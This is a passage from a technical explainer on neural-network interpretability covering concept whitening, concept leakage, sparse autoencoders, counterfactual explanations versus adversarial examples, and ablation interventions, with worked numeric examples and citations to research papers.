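The two variables are uncorrelated, although X determines Y completely. Correlation only measures how well a straight line relates two variables, and here the best straight line is flat.

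Mutual information measures any kind of dependence. It is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The uncertainty in Y, called its entropy, is 0.92 bits, and knowing X removes all of it.

If two nodes had these activations, rescaled to a variance of 1, the layer would be perfectly white. The next layer could still recover Y from X alone, because ReLU(X) + ReLU(−X) equals X² for these three values. If the network did this and didn't use the Y node, shuffling that node would change nothing, and its importance score would be 1 even if the answer depended heavily on the Y concept.

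Uncorrelated variables are independent in special cases, such as when they have a joint normal distribution. Concept whitening doesn't force activations to have a joint normal distribution.

### Reading three digits from one node

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested directly for shared information. They trained a small image network to decide whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. Using Chen and colleagues' code, they put a concept whitening layer at the network's last convolutional layer, which had eight channels. They aligned one node with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", but gave no examples for "is a 3", leaving the other six nodes free to represent it.

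The network passed the original checks. Its nodes were less correlated than in an ordinary network, cosines between pictures of different concepts were lower, and both aligned nodes had purity scores above 0.9. In most training runs only one of the two nodes scored above 0.8. The researchers selected a run in which both did, which was reasonable because they wanted to examine a network that had succeeded by the original standards.

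They then trained a second small network to recognise the three concepts from the activations of a single whitened node. It recognised each concept from any of the eight nodes with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 83% for always answering "no" if the six digits are equally common. Even the "is a 1" node contained enough information to identify a 3.

Mahinpei and colleagues give two reasons. First, uncorrelated nodes can still depend on each other, as in the example of X and Y. Second, purity is calculated from a single number per node, while the next layer receives the node's whole grid of activations. Suppose two pictures each produce a 4 × 4 grid with a single 4 and zeros elsewhere, but the 4 is in the top left corner of one grid and the bottom right corner of the other. Chen and colleagues' rule takes the largest activation in each 2 × 2 region and averages the four results, which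 gives 1 for both grids, even though a convolutional layer can easily distinguish them.

The experiment shows what a network could learn from one node, which may be more than this network used. Pooling after the whitened layer reduced each grid to one number, which removed much of the spatial detail before a single output node combined the eight numbers. Mahinpei and colleagues also don't report the same test on a network without whitening, so their result doesn't show whether whitening reduced the sharing.

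The objection is stronger for the larger networks in the original experiments. In ResNet18, another convolutional layer follows the 16th and receives the full grids. ResNet18 also has shortcut connections that carry activations around pairs of layers, so information about airplanes can reach the output without passing through the whitened layer.

The digit network's output weights are further evidence against the one-node claim. The weight on the "is a 1" node was 0.874 and the weight on the "is a 2" node was 0.056, although the two concepts matter equally to the correct answer. Someone reading the weights would conclude that 2s hardly mattered, but more likely the network recognised 2s largely through other nodes. This was one run of one small network, but one counterexample is enough to show that passing the purity checks doesn't guarantee that the claim is true.

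### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Leakage is information in a concept's node that doesn't belong to the concept. Researchers have studied it mostly in *concept bottleneck models*, which predict a list of named concepts and then compute the answer from those predictions alone. For example, a bird classifier might predict "hooked beak" and "white belly" before naming the species. Unlike a whitened layer, a standard bottleneck has no unlabelled nodes.

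Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even when the concepts had nothing to do with the answer. They removed all 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to predict "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two predictions. Since both concepts were always absent, it should have been right 50% of the time, but it reached 69%. The predictions were degrees of confidence, which varied because some digits resemble a 4 more than others do.

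Rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 removes some of this extra information. In another test, the researchers defined 100 meaningless concepts by slicing the space of images at random. Networks using the unrounded predictions told odd from even with 92% accuracy, compared with 78% for networks using the concepts' 0-or-1 labels. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) mistakenly describes the finding as showing more leakage with rounded values.

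Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In a third test, the answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the bottleneck had nodes for only two of them. Knowing the true values of those two gives at most 75% accuracy. When the researchers trained the whole model together, its accuracy exceeded 90% because the two nodes also carried information about the third concept. Adding a spare node didn't solve the problem, because it didn't reliably pick up the missing concept and in some runs carried information about the other two. Concept whitening may have the same problem, since it leaves most nodes spare.

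### Measuring leakage, and whether it is always bad

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing a node with the true concept. For concept i and answer y, they calculate

leakage = max( 0, [ I(ĉi, y) − I(ci, y) ] / H(y) )

Here ĉi is the node's activation, ci is the true value of the concept, I is mutual information and H is entropy. A similar score measures how much extra information the nodes share with each other.

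Suppose the answer is "c1 or c2", and each concept is independently present half the time. Knowing c1 removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the node for c1 outputs 0.9 when c1 is present, 0.4 when only c2 is present and 0.1 when neither is. With a threshold of 0.5, the node detects c1 perfectly. But its exact output also determines the answer, so its leakage score is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. Parisini and colleagues saw this kind of extra structure in models they trained on an "or" task.

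High accuracy therefore doesn't rule out leakage. Two of their models predicted every concept and every answer correctly on a dataset of synthetic shapes. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, one model did as well as a classifier trained on the true values, while the other fell 67 percentage points short because it had learned to rely on something in its nodes besides the concepts. Across eight datasets, the leakage score's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an earlier measure.

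Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measure leakage differently. They rank the concepts from least to most related to the answer. Then, starting with only the least related, they test how much better the predicted concepts are than the true ones at predicting the answer. On a scale from 0 to 100%, standard bottleneck models had leakage of 10% on bird photographs, 18% on synthetic shapes and 41% on celebrity faces. A low score can also occur when the nodes hold little information about anything. This may explain why another of their models had only 6% leakage on the synthetic shapes, since its answers were nearly random.

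Leakage often makes a model's answers more accurate. In 14 of 15 comparisons, Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when the list of concepts was incomplete. They add that shared information can help a model recover from a wrong concept prediction. Debole and colleagues say it isn't clear that leakage should always be avoided. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) describes a trade-off between high accuracy and avoiding the harm leakage can do when inputs differ from the training data.

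The case against leakage is strongest when people need to correct the concepts. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment based on concepts from a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model might encode it in the grade node. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about the spread. The leakage makes the node unsafe to read or edit, though someone who only wants accurate answers may welcome it.

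These scores come from bottleneck models and may not hold for whitened layers. A whitened layer also has unlabelled nodes that can carry extra information, so training puts less pressure on the named nodes to encode it. For the same reason, the network's output may depend less on the named nodes.

### Organising the unlabelled nodes

In *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, Barton, Le and colleagues (2026) try to make the unlabelled nodes easier to interpret by dividing the nodes into groups for broad concepts, such as a bird's beak or the colour of its nape (the back of its neck). Within each group, some nodes have specific labels, such as "red nape", and others are unlabelled.

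If a picture is labelled "red nape", training adjusts the rotation to increase the activation of the red-nape node, as in the original method. If a picture is known only to show a nape, training instead increases the activation of whichever node in the nape group is already most active. For example, if the nodes for red and white napes have activations of 0.2 and 0.5 and a free node has 0.9, training increases the free node's activation. Over time, the free node may come to represent a kind of nape that nobody labelled.

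To test this, Barton and colleagues included pictures of blue napes without giving them their own label. The eight pictures that most activated the free node showed consistently coloured birds, which the researchers take as evidence that the node had learned to detect blue napes. But eight pictures can't show what else the node responds to. Some of the top pictures for the "green nape" node had green leaves in the background instead of a green nape.

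Purity improved substantially on the larger set of bird concepts (36 specific concepts in nine groups). With the module in the seventh layer of ResNet18, average purity was 0.822, compared with 0.670 for the original method. On scene photographs, the difference largely disappeared in the deeper layers. Classification accuracy usually fell by less than two percentage points and never by more than five.

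The paper also reports a "baseline AUC" of 0.616 for its own method, with the same type of network, layer and concept set. This score uses "the full representation" and, despite its name, is not a score for the original method. The purity score of 0.822 ranks pictures only by the activation of the concept's own node. A third score, the masked AUC, uses only the concept's group and is 0.865.

The paper gives no formula for how other nodes enter the baseline AUC, and it doesn't reconcile 0.616 with 0.822. One possible explanation is that the AUC measures a node's activation relative to the rest of the layer. Suppose a picture of a red nape has an activation of 2 on the "red nape" node and 3 on the "red wing" node, while a picture of a white belly has 1 and 0. The red nape correctly ranks first on the "red nape" node alone. If we subtract the "red wing" activation, the scores become −1 and 1,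 which reverses the order. Leaving out the wing nodes restores the correct order.

If that explanation is right, the method separates concepts well within a group but leaves considerable confusion between groups. The paper doesn't report an AUC for the original method, so it is unclear whether the improvement in purity would hold under this stricter comparison. Mahinpei and colleagues' objection still applies, because purity depends on one number per node while the classifier receives the full grids.

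### Other versions of concept whitening

*Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) arranges concepts in a tree, with "Melrose", a variety of apple, under "apple". Pictures of a parent concept should also activate its children's nodes, so a child's node isn't meant to respond only to its own concept. An extra training objective keeps sibling concepts distinct but closer to each other than to their cousins. The researchers applied the method to 9,173 agricultural images in 21 classes. Each aligned node needs its own labelled class, unlike Barton and colleagues' free nodes.

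Another version was developed for diagnosing skin lesions, where one picture usually contains several concepts and doctors rarely have time to outline each one. It uses attention to find the part of the picture relevant to a concept. Barton and colleagues also cite a version for predicting molecular properties with graph neural networks, which process data made of connected items such as the atoms in a molecule.

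### More concepts than nodes

The rotation in concept whitening has one axis per node, so a layer of 512 nodes can have at most 512 perpendicular concept directions. A network may need to represent more concepts than that. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have nodes by using directions that aren't perpendicular, which works if only a few concepts occur at once. It would also explain why single nodes often respond to several unrelated things.

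For example, two nodes can represent three concepts, A, B and C, as directions 120° apart. To detect A, the next layer projects the activations onto A's direction and applies ReLU. The result is 1 when A occurs alone. When B or C occurs alone, the projection is −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. If A and B occur together, the results for A and B are both only 0.5.

Suppose the three concepts are equally common and occur one at a time. The two nodes are then already uncorrelated, so whitening merely rescales them, and the concepts stay 120° apart. If we align one node with A and the other with B, the rotation that scores highest on the training objective gives these activations:

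| Concept present | Node for A | Node for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.37 | −0.37 |
| B | −0.37 | 1.37 |
| C | −1 | −1 |

Both nodes have perfect purity, and the pictures that activate each node most all show its concept. The nodes are also uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. But each concept produces a different activation in each node, so either node alone is enough to tell which of the three concepts is present. No rotation could avoid this kind of overlap, because three directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions.

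Experiments on concept whitening have used far fewer concepts than nodes. Barton and colleagues' largest set had 38 specific concepts. These experiments therefore don't need too many labels, but the network may still represent many unlabelled concepts in the same nodes.

### Finding features before naming them

Sparse autoencoders, like the one in the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, deal with superposition by giving the activations more room. They turn a layer's activations z into a longer list of features f, and compute an approximation ẑ of the original activations from that list:

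f = ReLU(We·z + be) and ẑ = Wd·f + bd

Training chooses the two matrices and the biases to minimise

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ · Σi fi, with each column of Wd having length 1

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features. In the example with three concepts and two nodes, an autoencoder with three features could give A, B and C their own features. Nobody has to choose the concepts in advance, and the original network stays unchanged.

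Debole and colleagues describe a method called Discover-then-Name, which finds unnamed features with a sparse autoencoder and then labels them using CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. They left the method out of their experiments because the user can't choose the vocabulary. A doctor who needs a node for "irregular border" may not get one. As described at the start of this section, names based on the strongest activations also leave out what the weaker activations mean.

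The penalty can also distort the features. If a feature should have an activation of a, the best value under the formula is a − λ/2, so activations come out too weak. Concepts that always occur together may also merge. Suppose two such concepts have perpendicular directions and activations of 1. Separate features incur a total penalty of 2λ, but one feature pointing between them has an activation of 1.41 and a penalty of only 1.41λ, with the same reconstruction. Training therefore favors a single "airplane and sky" feature if the two always appear together.

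The result also depends on the number of features, the size of λ and the random starting point, so two autoencoders trained on the same layer can produce different features. Anything they fail to reconstruct belongs to no feature. Even a well-named feature may not predict what the network will do. In the 2026 experiment on GPT-2, attribution scores for autoencoder features poorly predicted the effects of changing those features.

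## Counterfactual explanations that change the input

A counterfactual explanation presents an input that resembles the original but gets a different output. Because it describes only inputs and outputs, it doesn't depend on finding a good name for something inside the network, as concept whitening and sparse autoencoders do.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that her income was £30,000 and she would have got the loan with £45,000. This assumes her other details stay the same. Anyone who can run the model can check the claim by entering the higher income, whereas an attribution score gives no such prediction about a particular input.

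### Searching for the closest input

Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the parameters. A counterfactual search keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input:

minimise over x′: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the counterfactual, y′ is the desired output and d measures distance. The first term penalises outputs that differ from y′, and the second penalises distance from x. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

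Suppose a bank uses the two-input network and refuses applicants when f is below 0.5. An applicant at (1, 1) is accepted with an output of 1, so her counterfactual describes what would have led to a refusal. The target is the boundary value of 0.5, and d is the total change in the two inputs. With λ = 5, it is best to leave the inputs unchanged, because this gives a loss of 1.25 and the best change gives 1.45. The search lowers the sum of the inputs from 2 to 0.55 with λ = 10, and to 0.505 with λ = 100.

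A gradient-following search that started at (1, 1) would never leave that point, because the network is saturated there. Wachter and colleagues start each search from several random points and keep the best result. They suggest offering the other results as alternative explanations.

For d they recommend adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by the feature's typical spread:

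d(x, x′) = Σk |xk − x′k| / MADk

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of a feature's values from their median. If five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £90,000, the median is £30,000 and the MAD is £10,000, so a rise of £15,000 counts as a change of 1.5. The standard deviation would be about £25,000 because of the one high earner. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features, which are easier to explain.

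### Why they left the network closed

Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation of automated decisions. They also doubted that explaining a network's internal logic would help the people affected, because networks had over ten million parameters and a person can hold only about seven items in working memory. Companies also had reasons to keep their models private, including protecting trade secrets and preventing applicants from gaming the system.

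They instead started from what a person might want to do with an explanation: understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. If the bank recorded an applicant's income as £30,000 when she earns £46,000, the counterfactual shows her that the error mattered, and she can contest the decision without knowing anything about hidden nodes.

A single counterfactual also reveals little about the model, but a collection of them can reveal much more. In the two-input example, someone who knows that the boundary is a straight line can draw all of it from the counterfactuals (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5).

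### The distance measure picks the explanation

The boundary in the example is the line x1 + x2 = 0.5, and anything just below it leads to a refusal. Here are three points on the boundary, with their distances from (1, 1):

| Boundary point | Change in x1 | Change in x2 | Total change | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
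| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.06 |

All three points tie on total change, as does every other point between the first two. The point (0.25, 0.25) is closest by straight-line distance. If x1 has twice the spread of x2, dividing each change by the feature's spread makes a change in x1 count half as much as the same change in x2, and (0, 0.5) is closest. If x2 has the larger spread, (0.5, 0) is closest. The network's parameters, and therefore the boundary, are the same in every case, so which point on the boundary becomes the explanation depends on the distance measure.

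The result also depends on which input values are permitted. If neither input can be negative, changing only one can't lead to a refusal. If negative values are allowed, changing only x1 can also reach the boundary, at (−0.5, 1). *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes *minimality*, changing as few features as possible, from *similarity*, staying as close as possible to the original input. The point (−0.5, 1) is better on minimality, while (0.25, 0.25) is better on similarity when measured by straight-line distance.

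Wachter and colleagues found large differences of this kind in a network that predicted law students' first-year grades. Its inputs were race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They asked what would give each student an average predicted grade. At first the search treated race as an ordinary number and returned meaningless values such as −0.3, so they restricted it to the two values in the data. These are the results for one Black student with a below-average prediction:

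| Distance measure | GPA | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared changes, original units | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The first measure changes the GPA by an impossible amount because GPAs have a smaller range than exam scores, so it counts even a large change in GPA as small. The first and last rows would give the student quite different advice, although both describe the same network.

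The closest counterfactuals under all three measures change the student's race, which is evidence that the prediction depends on it. If a change made no difference to the prediction, undoing it would give an even closer counterfactual, so every change in a truly closest counterfactual is necessary, given the others.

Wachter and colleagues point out that a network may still depend on an input that a counterfactual leaves unchanged. Their counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the same network made those predictions. In the two-input network, an applicant at (0.4, 0.2) reaches the boundary if x1 falls to 0.3. This counterfactual leaves x2 unchanged, even though the two inputs have identical weights.

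### Changing the input or changing the world

A counterfactual describes what the model would do with a different input, and the input can change even when the person it describes does not. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) imagines a loan applicant who gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has.

Honest applicants have the opposite problem. Following a counterfactual can lower their score, because changing one feature often changes others. Suppose a bank adds an applicant's income in thousands of pounds to twice her years in her current job, and lends if the total is at least 50. An applicant who earns £40,000 and has been in her job for four years scores 48. Her closest counterfactual might be an income of £42,000, which would bring her score to 50 if her years in the job stayed the same. But if she moves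 to a job that pays £45,000, her years in the job fall to zero and her score drops to 45.

Predicting her new score requires causal assumptions about which features an action changes and by how much. The network's parameters don't contain this information. A list of features that people can't change, such as age, helps only a little, because it leaves out how the remaining features affect each other.

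Using a counterfactual as medical advice also assumes that changing the input would change the patient's health. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict diabetes risk, and one of their counterfactuals was that a patient's risk score would have been 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3. Even if she could reach that level without altering any other input, only her score might improve and not her actual risk, because the level might only be a sign of the disease.

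Wachter and colleagues left out causal models because, they argue, accurate ones are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and someone checking her records for errors doesn't need one. They accept that causal models could help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment. Their argument for leaving them out is good for auditing and contesting decisions, since correcting a wrongly recorded income doesn't affect anything else in the file, but it is much weaker for advice about the future.

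Advice can also affect other people. The doctoral thesis *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* (Altmeyer, 2026) reports that minimising each individual's cost neglects hidden external costs that arise when people act on the advice.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

For photographs, the same search usually finds an adversarial example, which is useless as an explanation. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give a wrong answer. The method for finding one is nearly the same as the counterfactual search, and Wachter and colleagues call such an input "a counterfactual by a different name".

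The changes can be invisible because many tiny changes to pixels can add up to a large change in a class score. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and a class score is a weighted sum in which every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that increases the score raises it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, and the straight-line distance between the old and new images is also 1. A single pixel would have to change by 100 to have the same effect, so the shortest route spreads tiny changes over the whole image. Real networks are not this simple, and Freiesleben recounts several competing theories of why adversarial examples exist.

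Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same thing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that they are formally equivalent and that the difference lies in what the inputs mean to people, who can make sense of a change in income but not of a change in pixel 4,017. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which the methods are equivalent and derive upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) emphasises their different aims, since an attacker wants an imperceptible change and an applicant wants a short list of things to do.

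Freiesleben replies that aims vary from user to user, so they can't define either term. He proposes that an adversarial example has to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A classifier that is always right would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Starting from a picture of a 3, a search could find the most similar picture that the classifier calls a 9, and it would be a real 9. He adds that a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

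This argument is convincing, and it means that the network alone isn't enough to tell which of the two someone has found. In the two-input example, the network refuses an input just below (0.25, 0.25). Its parameters are the same whether the correct rule is to refuse totals below 0.5, which makes this refusal correct, or to refuse only when both inputs are 0, which makes it a mistake that an attacker could exploit.

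An adversarial example also gives accurate information about the network. If an invisible change to an image switches the label from "turtle" to "rifle", the network responds to that change. This may be useless to someone who wants to know which visible features matter, but it reveals a fault that a more attractive picture could hide.

### What realism adds and what it hides

To avoid such results, researchers also require the counterfactual to be *plausible*, meaning that it should look like a real example of the target class. This rules out, for example, a 19-year-old loan applicant with 20 years of work experience. For pictures, it rules out invisible noise and favours changes that people can see and describe.

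But the plausibility requirement removes the guarantee that every change was necessary. Take the earlier model that outputs x1 and ignores x2, with data split equally between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose again that an output below 0.5 means refusal. From (1, 1), the closest point on the boundary is (0.5, 1), which changes only x1. That point is unlike the data, so a search with a strict plausibility requirement would return (0, 0) instead. The change to x2 was unnecessary, because the output for (0, 1) is also 0, but a reader who saw only (0, 0) would naturally conclude that both inputs mattered.

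Realistic counterfactuals usually come from a second model that has learned what the data looks like. REVISE, for example, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs into short lists of numbers and reconstructs them. REVISE searches over these lists, so it can return only inputs that the autoencoder can produce. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) object that relying on a second model moves the job of learning realistic explanations from the classifier to that model.

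They illustrate this problem using a network that classified handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy. Three methods each turned the same 9 into a counterfactual 7. One result looked almost identical to the original 9, one looked like an adversarial example, and the one from REVISE looked much more like a 7. The network gave all three a very high probability of being a 7. All three are therefore valid counterfactuals, and the network's output can't show which best represents what it has learned.

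### Pictures from diffusion models

The most realistic visual counterfactuals come from diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting with noise and removing it in many small steps. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) use a diffusion model to change a photograph so that a chosen classifier assigns it to another class. They start the process partway through and penalise distance from the original to keep most of the photograph unchanged. For example, a horse might gain black and white stripes while the background stays the same.

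Guidance from the classifier alone is not enough to produce such pictures, so Augustin and colleagues also use a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, to steer the process away from meaningless changes. The final picture therefore depends on the second classifier and the diffusion model as well as the classifier being explained. If the picture shows stripes and a shorter mane, the stripes alone may have been enough to change the classifier's prediction, and the diffusion model may have shortened the mane because zebras have short manes.

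The method can still find real faults. On the website Machine Learning for Science, the researchers describe a classifier whose training pictures for "bee" contained many flowers. When they asked for a counterfactual in the class "bee", the method added flowers but no bees. The classifier labelled the altered picture "bee", which is good evidence that it accepts flowers alone as a bee. This is weaker evidence about why the method added flowers, since the steering classifier could have had the same fault if it had learned from the same photographs.

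Their medical example is harder to interpret. For a picture of a retina with signs of diabetic eye disease, the counterfactual for "healthy" removes red haemorrhages and yellow deposits and fills in interrupted arteries. Machine Learning for Science suggests that such pictures can help doctors see why a model made its decision. But a generator that makes realistic healthy retinas would tend to remove every sign of disease, even if the classifier had used only the haemorrhages. A doctor could check which signs the classifier used by restoring them one at a time and rerunning the classifier.

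*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) does without the steering classifier. It uses visual explanation algorithms to choose which region to change, then combines the gradient of the classifier being explained with a diffusion model. The counterfactual therefore depends on the visual explanation algorithms instead, and a poor choice of region would restrict it to the wrong part of the picture.

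Even a perfectly realistic picture can mislead. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) points out that a search among realistic images may exploit local behaviour that isn't typical of the classifier, and that most existing methods do nothing to prevent this. The problem is easy to miss by eye, yet Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) report in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* that evaluations often come down to inspecting individual pictures and running small user studies, which mainly measure how convincing the pictures are.

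### Plausible or faithful

Altmeyer and colleagues (2023) try to measure the tension between plausibility and faithfulness. They define a counterfactual's *implausibility* as its average distance from real examples of the target class, and its *unfaithfulness* as its average distance from inputs generated from the classifier itself. To generate these inputs, they start with random ones and repeatedly adjust them to raise the classifier's score for the class, adding some random noise at each step. The resulting inputs represent what the classifier has learned about the class, and may look nothing like real examples.

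Their own method, ECCCo, adds two penalties to the usual search. One discourages counterfactuals to which the classifier gives a low raw score for the target class, and the other discourages those about which its prediction is uncertain. These are the results for a dataset of California house prices, where lower is better in both columns:

| Model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
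| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | Basic search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | Basic search | 1.71 | 0.99 |

Each model combines the predictions of several networks. The basic search is Wachter and colleagues' method, and joint energy models are classifiers that also learn to generate realistic inputs. For the ordinary networks, REVISE gives much more plausible counterfactuals than ECCCo but somewhat less faithful ones. For the joint energy models, this trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness almost disappears, because what the model has learned about a class is closer to the real data.

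For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's advantage in faithfulness over REVISE is only about 7%, while its counterfactuals are more than three times as implausible. The faithfulness measure also favours ECCCo, since both rely on the classifier's raw scores.

A more basic problem is that two classifiers can make identical predictions for every input while their raw scores rise and fall in different places. A classifier computes probabilities from the differences between raw scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 5 and 4, about 73% and 27%. The procedure would generate different inputs for the two classifiers, and a counterfactual could be faithful to one and unfaithful to the other. "Faithful" here means consistent with the raw scores, which isn't the same as showing what the decision depended on.

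A newer approach changes the classifier so that faithful counterfactuals become plausible. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactuals while the network is learning. Training then raises the network's score for real examples of the target class and lowers its score for the counterfactuals. The network also learns to classify half-finished counterfactuals correctly, treating them as adversarial examples that differ only slightly from the original input. For features that people can't change, such as age, the method ignores any difference between the counterfactual and the real example, which should encourage the network to rely on other features.

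Across nine datasets, implausibility fell by an average of 16% compared with ordinary training. It fell by 59% on a synthetic dataset of concentric circles and by 10 to 11% on three datasets about credit and housing, but did not change significantly on census data. The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" also comes from the circles dataset, but uses a second measure of plausibility.

The distance to a counterfactual that doesn't change the protected features fell by 18% on average. It fell by 66% on one credit dataset, but rose by 18% on another and by 35% on handwritten digits. The researchers think the extra distance needed for plausibility probably outweighed the benefit in those two cases. On the digits, the ordinary network also had very short counterfactuals that were adversarial examples, so the increase there was partly an improvement.

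Shorter distances didn't always mean that the network relied less on age. On the credit dataset with the 66% reduction, sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71, as measured with Integrated Gradients. On the credit dataset where the distance increased, sensitivity fell from 0.20 to 0. Someone who wants a network to ignore age should therefore measure its sensitivity to age directly.

In the thesis that includes both papers, Altmeyer argues that pursuing plausibility "at all costs" is misguided because it can lead people to trust untrustworthy systems. The experiments support a narrower claim. A plausible counterfactual is a poor guide to a network that has learned something implausible, but plausibility and faithfulness can largely coincide in a network trained to learn the data well. Counterfactual training produces a new network, so it can't explain a decision that an existing network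 has already made.

### What a counterfactual leaves open about the nodes

If an exact search finds that the closest refusal to (1, 1) is 1.06 away, the network must accept every input nearer than that. A gradient search doesn't prove this, because it might have missed a closer refusal. It shows only that the boundary is no farther away than the point it found. Both results describe how the function behaves near one input.

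That does not show how the network computes its output. If neither input can be negative, the original network and the alternative from earlier, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), have the same counterfactuals from (1, 1), whatever the distance measure. But their hidden nodes behave differently. When the input moves from (1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25), the hidden node in the original network goes from 0 to 0.5, while the two in the alternative go from 2 to 0.5 and from 1 to 0.

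Someone with access to the network could record the activations for the original input and the counterfactual, then look for the nodes that changed most. That narrows the search, but a node can change without affecting the answer. If we add a node that computes ReLU(x1) and give it an output weight of 0, its activation falls from 1 to 0.25 between the two inputs, although it contributes nothing to either output. To distinguish it from the nodes that matter, we have to change the nodes themselves.

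## Counterfactual tests that change the nodes

Changing the nodes directly shows that the ReLU(x1) node is idle. With the input held at (1, 1), setting that node's activation to 0.25 leaves the output at 1. Setting h to 0.5, its value at (0.25, 0.25), lowers the output to 0.5.

Such an intervention changes nothing before the node, and the rest of the network runs on from the new value. Its effect is the difference between two outputs:

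effect = (output with the node set to v) − (normal output)

The researcher has to choose v, and the main kinds of intervention differ in where v comes from.

### Replacing an activation

Ablation replaces an activation with a value that is supposed to carry no information about the current input. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the node's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input picked at random. On the four inputs made of 0s and 1s, h is 1 once and 0 three times, so its mean is 0.25:

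| Input | Normal output | h set to 0 | h set to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Setting h to zero changes the output from 0 to 1 at (0, 0) but has no effect at (1, 1), where h is already 0. A node's effect therefore depends on the input, so the claim that "h matters" is incomplete without a set of inputs.

The effect also depends on the replacement value. Because h is 0 whenever the inputs total at least 1, zeroing it at (0, 0) has the same result as switching the inputs on, rather than just removing a signal. The mean is a value that h never takes on these four inputs. Resample ablation uses only values that occur, but its result varies between draws. Here the output is 1 in three quarters of the draws and 0 in the rest.

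*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later nodes rely on a node's average activation as if it were a bias. For example, if an activation varies between 4.9 and 5.1, zeroing it removes about 5, although the activation carries information only by varying within a range of 0.2.

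They instead used means calculated over similar sentences with three unrelated names. These means preserve the sentence's grammar but not the information about which name occurs twice. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces the mean with a constant found by optimisation.

### Copying activations from another prompt

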